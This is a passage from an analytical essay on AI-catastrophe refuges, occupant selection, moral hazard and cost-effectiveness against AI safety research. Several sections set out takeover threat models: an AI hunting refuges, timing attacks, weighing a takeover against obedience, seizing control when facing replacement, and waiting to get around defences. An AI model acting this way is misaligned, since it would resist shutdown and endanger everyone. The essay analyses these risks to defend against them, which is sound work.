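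Hardin's story also begins with everyone already in the boat or the water, and leaves out how they got there. After an AI catastrophe, some of the people in bunkers might have helped cause it. Those shut out would have a much stronger claim against them than against someone who had no part in it and happened to get a place.

### Families at the door of government bunkers

Governments mostly assigned bunker places by office and left out officials' families, which put off US House Speaker O'Neill and Chief Justice Warren. Canada's prime minister John Diefenbaker reportedly said he would not use his government's bunker outside Ottawa without his wife.

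Admitting workers' families leaves fewer places for workers. If each worker brought two relatives, a refuge with 100 places would hold 33 workers. Without families it could hold 100, but if half of them refused to leave home, only 50 would come. Planners could do better than either by choosing couples in which both partners have a needed skill. If each couple had one child, 33 couples would bring 66 skilled people and 33 children to start the next generation.

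People with family outside might open the bunker door early, which in a pandemic could kill everyone inside. Switzerland avoids this problem by planning a place for every resident near home, but the protection is much simpler.

### Wealth, office, skill or lottery

| Way of choosing | Who gets in | Use for recovery | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Buyers, their guests and staff | Low, unless the staff are numerous and skilled | Low, particularly if buyers helped to cause the danger |
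| Office | Officials, chosen by their posts | Keeps someone able to give lawful orders, but adds few practical skills | Defensible if officials work for the people outside |
| Skill | People in listed trades | Highest | Depends on who makes the list |
| Lottery | Anyone whose name comes up | Uncertain in a small group | Equal chances for everyone who enters |

Choosing occupants by pure lottery is risky for a small refuge. In many rich countries, about four people in every thousand are doctors. At that rate, a random group of 100 has only a one-in-three chance of including at least one.

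Choosing a refuge's occupants by skill gives power to the selectors. In the early 1960s a hospital programme in Seattle had too few kidney machines for its patients, and a committee of local people decided who would get treatment. They considered factors such as income, marriage and church membership, and critics later accused them of favouring people like themselves. A refuge committee looking for "useful" survivors could easily do the same, so it should test narrow abilities, such as running a reactor or setting a broken leg, and not judge people's general worth.

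In 1842 an American court suggested a rule that combined essential skills with a lottery. The ship *William Brown* had sunk after hitting an iceberg, and sailors in an overloaded longboat threw at least 14 passengers into the sea. At the trial of one of the sailors, Alexander Holmes, the judge said that the boat could keep the sailors it needed to steer and row. Any other sailors had no better claim to a place than the passengers, and the people aboard should have drawn lots. The jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter.

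A refuge for 150 people could follow the same rule. It might reserve 60 places for 30 essential jobs, two people per job, and draw lots for each job among everyone who passed its test. The other 90 places could go to partners and children, and to people drawn from the surrounding district, whose goodwill the refuge would need. This would serve recovery almost as well as choosing entirely by skill, and outsiders would have less reason to call it favouritism.

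If the refuge changed its crew every year, as Jebari proposed, who got a place would depend largely on when the catastrophe began. Someone who served one year in ten would have a one-in-ten chance of being inside at the time. An AI that chose when to attack could ruin even this rough fairness, for instance by striking when it knew the crew was weakest.

Fair selection also conflicts with secrecy. A hostile AI could read the list of winners from a public lottery, while outsiders could not check a secret committee for favouritism. The conflict is strongest for the sealed refuge that a pandemic would require. After a power shutdown, a town could open its store of food, hand tools and manuals to anyone who came, without having to select people.

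## Does visible preparation weaken prevention?

A refuge could change how hard people try to prevent a loss of control, even if nobody ever uses it. Developers and officials who expect to survive might take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. The public might become fatalistic, believing that leaders have accepted the catastrophe, and might stop pressing for safeguards. Or preparation might make the danger vivid and raise support for preventing it, an effect psychologists call risk salience.

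### Decision-makers who expect to survive

An owner whose house is insured against fire has less reason to install sprinklers, because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. A developer with a refuge has a similar incentive. Suppose his project has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, and he would lose L by dying in it. His refuge gives him a chance s of surviving, and his life afterwards would be worth a fraction v of his present one. His expected loss is

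p × L × (1 − s × v)

He will therefore accept a risk 1 ÷ (1 − s × v) times as large for the same gain as he would without a refuge. The table assumes that he would accept a 10 per cent risk without a refuge and that life afterwards would be half as good.

| Chance of survival he expects from the refuge | Risk of catastrophe he will accept |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 10.3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 11.1 per cent |
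| 50 per cent | 13.3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 18.2 per cent |

A developer who expects little protection from his bunker behaves almost as if he had none, and Altman says he expects little from his. A bunker also has less effect on the risk a developer accepts if he cares about more than his own life. If his own survival is half of what he fears losing, a 90 per cent chance of survival raises the risk he accepts to 12.9 per cent instead of 18.2 per cent.

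The risk a bunker owner accepts depends on how likely he thinks he is to survive. If he expects a 90 per cent chance of survival but the true figure is 5 per cent, he accepts an 18.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and his own chance of dying rises from 10 to about 17 per cent. An ineffective bunker that its owner trusts is therefore worse for everyone, including him, than no bunker.

*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models a similar problem for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the model, a dependable cooling programme lowers the carbon tax and discourages research into removing carbon dioxide from the air. Under the standard assumptions, the programme suppresses that research until the concentration of carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today. When the model includes a risk that the programme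 suddenly stops, the effect on research reverses. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a backstop does less harm to prevention when people know it is unreliable.

Evidence from driving is mixed on whether protection encourages risk-taking. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* cites research in which traffic deaths rose by 2 per cent for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, with a stronger link where insurance removed the threat of being sued. The research found no evidence that seat-belt laws made people drive more dangerously. A refuge is more like a seat belt, since it protects its owner physically but doesn't change their legal liability. A selfish developer would already be ignoring the losses of eight billion other people, which would distort their choice far more than having a refuge that might not work.

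### What the climate experiments found

Critics of geoengineering fear that hearing about it will make people less willing to cut emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this on 2,284 Americans without telling them that the study was about climate. Some read a neutral text on geoengineering, some read about ordinary emission cuts and some read nothing about climate. Each could then give a charity up to 30 pence that they had earned during the study.

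Of those who read about geoengineering, 15.4 per cent gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.8 per cent of those who read nothing about climate. Support for a carbon tax was 3.71 in the first group and 3.80 in the second on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. The results rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the share who donated. A modest effect is still possible, because 5 points would be a third of that share.

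*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans and also found no significant effect on support for climate policy. People who read about geoengineering became 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve climate change without emission cuts. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) tested different appeals for an environmental charity on about 340,000 Facebook users. Mentioning geoengineering made little difference unless the messenger or the wording was extreme.

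Wording also mattered in an earlier American experiment by Raimi and colleagues. A very optimistic description, which suggested that little more would need to be done, lowered support for cutting emissions. A company selling bunker places has a financial incentive to write that kind of description.

Adapting to climate damage is a closer comparison with a refuge, because both limit harm without addressing its cause. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology, presented as a way to save water, cut emissions or cope with drought. Presenting it as protection against drought did not lower support for cutting emissions. It raised support among political moderates, but a second experiment did not replicate the increase.

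Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, showed short videos to some of the 513 Norwegian farmers in their study. A video about planting cover crops to adapt to climate change increased support for national policy on farm emissions, while a video about planting them to cut emissions did not. Neither video led more farmers to plant the crops, as measured by applications for a government subsidy. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, by contrast, starts from the premise that attention to adaptation weakens students' intentions to cut emissions, and reports three experiments with 1,500 students in China that looked for ways to counteract this effect.

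People seem to believe in moral hazard more than they display it. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) found that Britons thought the argument for it more convincing than the argument against. In a laboratory game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo review, players acting as citizens did not cut back on prevention when geoengineering was available, but players acting as policymakers expected them to. Officials might therefore hide useful preparations because they fear a public reaction that would not happen.

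None of these experiments involved a refuge from AI. Most tested one short message, and years of living with a real programme could have a different effect. Refuges might also cause even less complacency than geoengineering, which would cool the whole planet, because a refuge for 150 people gives everyone else no reason to relax.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about executives and ministers. Wagner, who co-wrote the Facebook study, told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion often matters a lot less than what vested interests want (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024). In AI, the people with those vested interests are the same small group who can afford private refuges.

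### Does talk of catastrophe make people give up?

Research on AI warnings gives some indirect evidence about fatalism. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity raised people's rating of AI's ability to do this by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and job losses.

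Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, offers a more direct comparison. She gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three about AI catastrophe: a frightening one, one emphasising promising ways to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope. All three raised support for regulating AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not significant, and part of that article's effect came from people's belief that regulation would work. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

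If people stay engaged because they believe safeguards work, a government that announced shelters without mentioning prevention could do harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs. They work for advocacy groups, which have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people.

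People who expect a catastrophe do not always give up on preventing it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people after a Harvard talk in March 2026 about a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent, and 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority. But people who attend such a talk are unlikely to have given up.

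Making the danger vivid may also add less than its supporters hope. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. When warnings work, they may change what people want governments to do more than what people do themselves. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, information that AI tools could erode children's mathematical skills did not reduce parents' demand for the tools but increased support for collective restrictions. The Norwegian farmers showed a similar pattern. None of the studies of AI warnings showed people a refuge or shelter, so it is still unknown whether refuges cause fatalism.

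### Did civil defence make nuclear war more thinkable?

There was a long dispute over the same question during the Cold War. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn argued that shelters could save tens of millions of people and would make American threats more believable, since a country that could not survive a war could hardly threaten to start one. His opponents replied that leaders who expected to survive would take greater risks, and that a rival might see a large shelter programme as preparation for a surprise attack.

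In the 1970s some American analysts feared that Soviet shelters would embolden Moscow. A 1978 US intelligence assessment concluded instead that Soviet leaders could not be confident in their civil defences, and that the programme would not lead them to deliberately risk a nuclear attack. This fits the formula for the developer's refuge, in which a refuge has little effect on a developer's risk-taking if the developer doubts it will work.

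Public preparation sometimes strengthened opposition to nuclear weapons. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told families how to build a shelter from doors and mattresses. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand to about 100,000 by the middle of the decade, though the arrival of American cruise missiles in Britain was probably a bigger cause of that growth. In the United States, many towns refused to take part in plans to evacuate cities, and the government abandoned the plans in the mid-1980s.

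Historians disagree about what civil defence achieved. Guy Oakes's *The Imaginary War* (1994) argues that the American programme of the 1950s was meant to make citizens accept nuclear deterrence by persuading them that they could survive a war. Dee Garrison's *Bracing for Armageddon* (2006) stresses the protesters, who helped convince the public that nobody could survive one. Edward Geist's *Armageddon Insurance* (2019) compares the two superpowers and concludes that both mostly failed to protect their people, and that rivalries between institutions shaped policy more than strategy did. These histories are better evidence about public opinion and budgets than about what a leader would have done in a crisis. Because the programmes were small and there was no nuclear war, the dispute between Kahn and his critics was never properly tested.

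### Would preparation make leaders readier to shut down an AI?

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will order a shutdown more readily if people can survive it, which is the opposite of moral hazard. He also thinks the damage needed to justify a shutdown should be roughly proportional to the damage the shutdown would do.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an AI takeover would kill all eight billion people and a power shutdown would kill 800 million. A leader who wants to minimise expected deaths should order the shutdown once the chance of a takeover exceeds 10 per cent. If food stores and hand-operated waterworks cut the shutdown's toll to 80 million, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. These death tolls are invented, but a lower threshold would matter a great deal because officials may be unable to confirm a loss of control quickly, as Gruetzemacher notes.

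The drawback is more false alarms. A leader who acted on a 2 per cent chance would be wrong 49 times in 50, and each mistake would still kill 80 million people. Leaders may also hesitate for reasons that food stores do not remove, such as economic damage or fear that a rival country will keep its own AI running.

Confidence that society could recover might also make leaders more willing to allow dangerous AI. Gruetzemacher offers no data on how officials would behave in either case. He recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development, and politicians might choose it instead for the same reason. In climate politics, according to *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*, Americans' preference for adaptation over emission cuts depends on their party and on how adaptation is described.

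### Would it deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation would deter an AI by increasing the uncertainty it faces and making the threat of shutdown more credible. Suppose an AI values success at W, failure at zero and continued obedience at K. It gains from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than K ÷ W. If K is 40 per cent of W, preparation that cuts its chance of success from 50 to 30 per cent would deter it.

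The argument that visible preparation deters an AI fails if obedience is worth almost nothing to the AI. A system about to be replaced may try to take control whatever the odds. A patient system could wait until it had found a way around the preparations, and that delay would help only if people used it for prevention. An AI might also attack early if it saw that defences were half built and would soon be much stronger.

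Deterrence also requires the AI to know about the preparations, which conflicts with keeping a shelter hidden from it. But food reserves and physical switches at power stations can be public. Gruetzemacher limits the deterrence claim to AI systems that deliberately seek control, so it does not apply to a gradual loss of control that no system intends. Nobody yet knows whether real AI systems would make such a calculation.

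### Protecting a few or protecting everyone

Gruetzemacher's argument is about whole populations, so it does not support private bunkers.

| Preparation | Whose risk falls | Likely effect on leaders and developers | Effect on an AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's private refuge | The owner's, and that of a few others | More risk-taking, if he trusts it | None |
| A bunker for officials | The officials' | They can still give orders, but may care less about public harm | Lower, if they can cut off power from inside |
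| Food reserves and hand controls for everyone | Most people's | Readier to order a shutdown, and perhaps to allow riskier AI | Lower, if the threat of shutdown is believable |

Officials with their own food supply might order a shutdown too readily because they would not go hungry. If they had to rely on the same stores as everyone else, they would have a personal reason to keep the stores full and avoid needing them.

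Open testing would help prevent false confidence. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes trials of fertilising the ocean with iron so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Critics had feared that field trials would create moral hazard, but more than a dozen of them cast doubt on the method, and policymakers lost interest in it. Similarly, a published drill in which a shelter's pumps failed after a week could lead an overconfident owner to doubt the shelter.

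Governments could also announce preparations and prevention measures together. In the survey by Antoan and colleagues, people who read about geoengineering alone became slightly less convinced that cutting emissions would work, while people who also read about emission cuts became more convinced. Residents may likewise become more confident in prevention if their town opens a food stockpile and explains on the same day what the government is doing to keep AI under control.

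## What preparation buys compared with prevention

The money for a refuge could instead pay for prevention, meaning work that lowers the chance of a loss of control, such as alignment research, security and regulation. A fair comparison is based on how much each option reduces the chance of a permanent disaster for the same money, adjusted for side effects such as moral hazard.

### The break-even condition

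Let p be the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, w the share of such catastrophes in which a refuge could help, s the chance that the refuge survives, and r the chance that it then makes the difference to recovery. The refuge's benefit is

p × w × s × r

Prevention that cuts p by a fraction f gains p × f. Since p appears in both expressions it cancels, and for the same money the refuge wins only if

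w × s × r > f

People who disagree about how likely a loss of control is can therefore still agree on which option is the better buy.

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 0.05, s is 0.2 and r is 0.1. The value of w is low because a refuge could help with few kinds of loss of control, and s is a little higher than the 11 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years in the earlier example. Their product is 0.001, so the refuge would rescue civilisation in one catastrophe out of a thousand. Spending the same money on prevention would do as well if it cut the risk by a thousandth, for example from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent. Even if a surviving refuge were certain to make the difference, the product would be only 1 per cent.

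Estimating f is harder. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, adapted a model of AI safety research from the Oxford Prioritisation Project. They assume that, on average, 500 researchers will be working on safety when dangerous AI systems arrive, and that doubling the work would avert another 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. In the model, funding one more researcher for a whole career costs $6 million, and each recruit eventually adds 2.3 people to the field by drawing in others. Returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of effort brings the same gain.

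By these averages, $100 million pays for about 17 careers and adds 38 researchers in the end. It cuts the risk by

3 per cent × log₂(1 + 38 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.32 per cent

That is about three times the benefit of the example refuge. The refuge would be the better investment only if it cost less than about $30 million. That threshold depends heavily on what doubling the safety work would achieve, for which Denkenberger and colleagues gave a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent.

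| Bad outcomes averted by doubling safety work | Price below which the example refuge wins |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $1.3 billion |
| 1 per cent | $94 million |
| 3 per cent | $30 million |
| 10 per cent | $9 million |

A retired submarine rebuilt as a refuge for about $1 billion would be a good buy only near the top of the table. For a small recovery cache costing $1 million, the product of w, s and r needs to exceed only about 0.003 per cent, or one in 30,000. A few crates of seeds and manuals on an existing submarine or a remote island might meet that threshold.

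### Moral hazard and other catastrophes

If a refuge leads people to take more risks, p rises by some proportion m, and the refuge's net benefit is w × s × r − m. In the example, a rise of 0.1 per cent cancels the whole benefit. The developer in the earlier example, who thought his refuge gave him only a 5 per cent chance of survival, accepted a risk 2.6 per cent higher than he would have without it. If developers like him were responsible for a twenty-fifth of the total risk, their extra risk-taking would cancel the benefit.

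Denkenberger and colleagues estimated moral hazard from the history of nuclear arsenals. Research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war about tenfold. Arsenals then shrank by about 20 per cent before the Cold War ended, which they think reduced the potential damage by about 10 per cent. A rise of roughly 1,000 per cent in expected harm therefore led to a 10 per cent fall in potential damage, a ratio of 100 to 1.

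By that ratio, a refuge that reduced the expected harm by 0.1 per cent would raise the risk by only 0.001 per cent. But the method assumes that people respond to their actual level of protection, and bunker owners may misjudge theirs.

Refuges are worth more because they are also useful in other catastrophes. The next table adds engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The probabilities are the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which Shulman and Thornley also use in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The values of w, s and r are invented.

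| Catastrophe | Chance in 100 years | w | s | r | Benefit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI | 10 per cent | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3 per cent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5 per cent | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The refuge does much better in a pandemic because nobody is hunting for it. It would probably survive a nuclear war, but many people outside would too, so r is tiny. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics include only catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity's potential, while his figure for nuclear war includes every full-scale war.

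The total of 0.068 percentage points is nearly seven times the benefit in AI catastrophes alone, and it raises the price below which the refuge is a better buy than prevention from $30 million to about $220 million. With other catastrophes included, p no longer cancels out of the comparison. If the risk from AI were 20 per cent instead of 10, the refuge's benefit in other catastrophes would be worth half as much relative to prevention.

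However, the money could instead go towards preventing pandemics. Beckstead ranked refuges below both biosecurity and making farming and industry more resilient. Biosecurity also protects people from smaller outbreaks, which are much more likely than one that kills nearly everybody. Resilient farming and industry would help all the survivors of a catastrophe instead of a few.

### Lives saved now and lives in the future

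So far the comparison has counted only whether civilisation lasts. Prevention also saves the people who would have died. Suppose that p is 10 per cent and that a loss of control would kill everyone outside the refuge. A refuge for 100 people would then save, on average,

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 lives

Cutting the risk by 0.1 per cent of its value would save, on average,

8 billion × 0.1 × 0.001 = 800,000 lives

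The two options protect the long-term future equally well, but one saves eight million times as many people alive today. They are nearly equal in value only to someone who thinks the future matters so much that eight billion present lives barely affect the total.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify much more spending on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, or five-ninths of a population of nine billion. Combining Ord's three estimates gives a 17 per cent chance of such a catastrophe over 100 years, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The cost-benefit analysis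 governments already use for road safety and similar policies would justify spending a lot to reduce a risk of that size.

Refuges would not pass the same test because they protect so few living people. Shulman and Thornley class them as "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They think governments should fund such goods when citizens are willing to pay for them, and that people who care about the distant future should try to persuade others. A $1 billion refuge would cost each American only about $3. But a government that followed this advice would pay for prevention out of its ordinary budget and for refuges only if voters asked for them.

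Food reserves and waterworks that people can run by hand are different, because they protect living people and could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

### Two studies of preparing whole populations

Denkenberger and colleagues compared preparations of this second kind with research on AGI safety. Their 2021 study covers the loss of electricity and industry. Their 2022 study covers resilient foods, which could be produced with little sunlight if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on methane. Neither study models a refuge or an AI that hunts survivors.

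Both studies use the same basic calculation:

benefit per dollar = yearly chance of the catastrophe × years the preparation stays useful × share of humanity's long-term potential lost × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost

A computer repeats the calculation 32,000 times, drawing each input from a range of values, and produces a spread of answers. The other side of the comparison combines the model of safety researchers described above with an average chance of AI catastrophe of about 5 per cent, half of Ord's figure.

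The industry study has two versions. Denkenberger chose most of the inputs for the first, and others came from a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Anders Sandberg, a co-author at Oxford, chose the inputs for the second. The averages for a worldwide loss of industry are far apart:

| Input | Model 1 (Denkenberger and the poll) | Model 2 (Sandberg) |
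|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.3 per cent | 0.09 per cent |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Long-term potential lost | 16 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that the preparations preserve about 0.5 per cent of humanity's long-term potential in Model 1 and about 0.004 per cent in Model 2, a difference of more than a hundredfold. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how much good the preparations would do.

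The preparations, mainly the shortwave radios, printed instructions and response plans described earlier, look cheap partly because preventing a loss of electricity is so expensive. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that hardening the world's power grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $100 billion, thousands of times as much as the radios and plans.

The foods study surveyed researchers on global catastrophes, who expected a full-scale nuclear war to destroy 42 per cent of humanity's long-term potential on average. Sandberg's average was 7 per cent, but he expected the preparation to stay useful for about 75 years instead of 20, so the two versions gave similar results.

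| Study and version | Chance that the last dollar beats AGI safety | Average benefit of the last dollar, relative to AGI safety | Chance that the first dollar beats AGI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, Model 1 | 88 per cent | 20 times | Over 99 per cent |
| Industry, Model 2 | 50 per cent | 0.05 times | 99 per cent |
| Foods, survey | 84 per cent | 6 times | 98 per cent |
| Foods, Sandberg | 93 per cent | 3 times | 99 per cent |

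The last dollar is the 30 millionth in the first row, the 50 millionth in the second and the 100 millionth for foods. In the second row, preparation has an even chance of doing more good than AGI safety but does only a twentieth as much good on average, because a small part of the range for AGI safety contains very large benefits. Someone who wants the most expected good should go by the average, which favours safety research.

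The results for the first dollar depend on the assumption of logarithmic returns, under which the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Preparation for a loss of industry had received under $100,000, so in Model 1 the first dollar is worth about 300 times as much as the 30 millionth.

Denkenberger and two of his co-authors work at ALLFED, which could gain funding from the results. But the authors do not want to take money from AGI safety, which they consider the more important problem. They think it should receive more money in total, and they recommend increasing the funding of both.

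### What the evaluators criticised

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of the foods study. Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, gave it 40 out of 100. Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, gave it 80, and Janzwood (2023), in *Evaluation 3*, gave it 65.

Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, was the most critical. He objected to comparing resilient foods with AGI safety instead of with doing nothing, since a mediocre project looks good beside a poor one. He also found the evidence weak, because only eight of the 32 researchers answered the survey and two of them had co-written the study. The version with Sandberg's figures was in effect a survey of one person, who was also a co-author.

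Two of Bates's objections could reverse the result. The study weights far-future benefits the same as benefits today, without testing any other weighting. It also assumes that less than $100 million of research could prevent a large part of the long-term harm from a nuclear war, which Bates found absurd on its face. He concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this study alone.

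He also questioned the logarithmic returns, because the first dollar buys nothing if a new food is useless until somebody has finished inventing it. This objection is even stronger against a refuge, since a half-built bunker protects nobody. It is weaker against manuals and radios, because each one is useful by itself.

Hanea, who builds probability models, gave a more favourable review but asked whether the food and AI calculations were independent. A nuclear war could destroy chip factories, for example, and so delay advanced AI. Janzwood, a political scientist, worried that policymakers would read a figure such as 84 per cent as the result of an experiment, although it combines expert guesses. He suggested also giving the result in words, such as "high confidence".

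In a reply posted with the preprint, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs when he chose his own. Denkenberger and colleagues defended their assumption of logarithmic returns, arguing that early research is cheap and makes later work more likely to succeed.

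The evaluations don't cover the industry study, but most of the criticisms apply to it too. It uses nearly the same model of AGI safety, and its poll took place just after a presentation on the subject.

### Safety spending since the studies

Both studies estimate the value of safety research once the field has received $3 billion, equivalent to 500 careers at $6 million each. In 2022 Denkenberger and colleagues put actual spending at about $10 million a year, with more than $1 billion pledged.

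The field has grown a great deal since then. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has had a budget of about £66 million a year. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as governance. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so any total for 2026 would be a guess.

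With logarithmic returns, each extra dollar does half as much good in a field twice as large. If the safety model started from 1,000 researchers instead of 500, the price below which the example refuge beats safety research would double to about $60 million. In the industry study's Model 2, the last dollar spent on preparation would do a tenth as much good as one spent on safety research, instead of a twentieth, so safety research would still be the better use of money. Each researcher may also have become more productive as the field grew, since there are now capable AI systems to study, but the model does not include this.

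### Applying the studies to an AI shutdown

The industry study is most relevant to AI if people shut down the world's power or networks to stop an AI system. Denkenberger and colleagues do not estimate how likely such a shutdown is, but their other inputs can give a rough idea of what preparing for one is worth.

Assume that one loss of control in ten ends in a worldwide shutdown that stops the AI, and that nine-tenths of the stores and radios remain usable, since nobody is hunting for them. With Model 1's averages, the preparation is worth

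0.1 × 0.9 × 0.16 × 0.4 ≈ 0.58 per cent

of the harm from a permanent loss of control. By the safety model with 500 researchers, the same $30 million of prevention would avert about 0.1 per cent, so preparation wins by nearly six to one. With Model 2's averages, preparation is worth only about 0.02 per cent, against 0.16 per cent for $50 million of prevention, and prevention wins by more than eight to one.

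How preparation compares with prevention depends mainly on how much of the harm radios, instructions and plans would prevent, which is 40 per cent in Model 1 and 3 per cent in Model 2. A trial in which a town lived without power for a few weeks could narrow that range at a small fraction of the cost of either option. No similar trial could settle the value of s for a hidden refuge, because nobody can test a refuge against a hostile superintelligence.

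Gruetzemacher expects food reserves to make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. This calculation also leaves out any takeovers prevented this way, because that benefit counts as prevention.

### Judging recovery odds alone

Preparation can improve the odds of recovery while making the overall outlook worse. The chance of a permanent disaster is

p × (1 − q)

where q is the chance of recovery after a catastrophe. Suppose that a programme of refuges raises q from 10 to 12 per cent, but overconfident developers let p rise from 10 to 11 per cent. The chance of a permanent disaster then rises from 9 to about 9.7 per cent. Anyone who tracked only the odds of recovery would count the programme as a success.

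Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar structure in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, without estimating probabilities. They divide the path to permanent disaster into steps: a dangerous process starts, affects the real world, spreads, escapes attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe and finally defeats recovery. Prevention acts on the early steps and refuges on the last. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one step lowers the risk only on that path, so claims about overall risk also require checking other routes and shared weaknesses.

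The same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. A power company that trains its staff to run the grid by hand makes it easier both to cut off an AI and to restore power afterwards. A sealed refuge helps only with recovery, so that benefit has to justify its whole cost.
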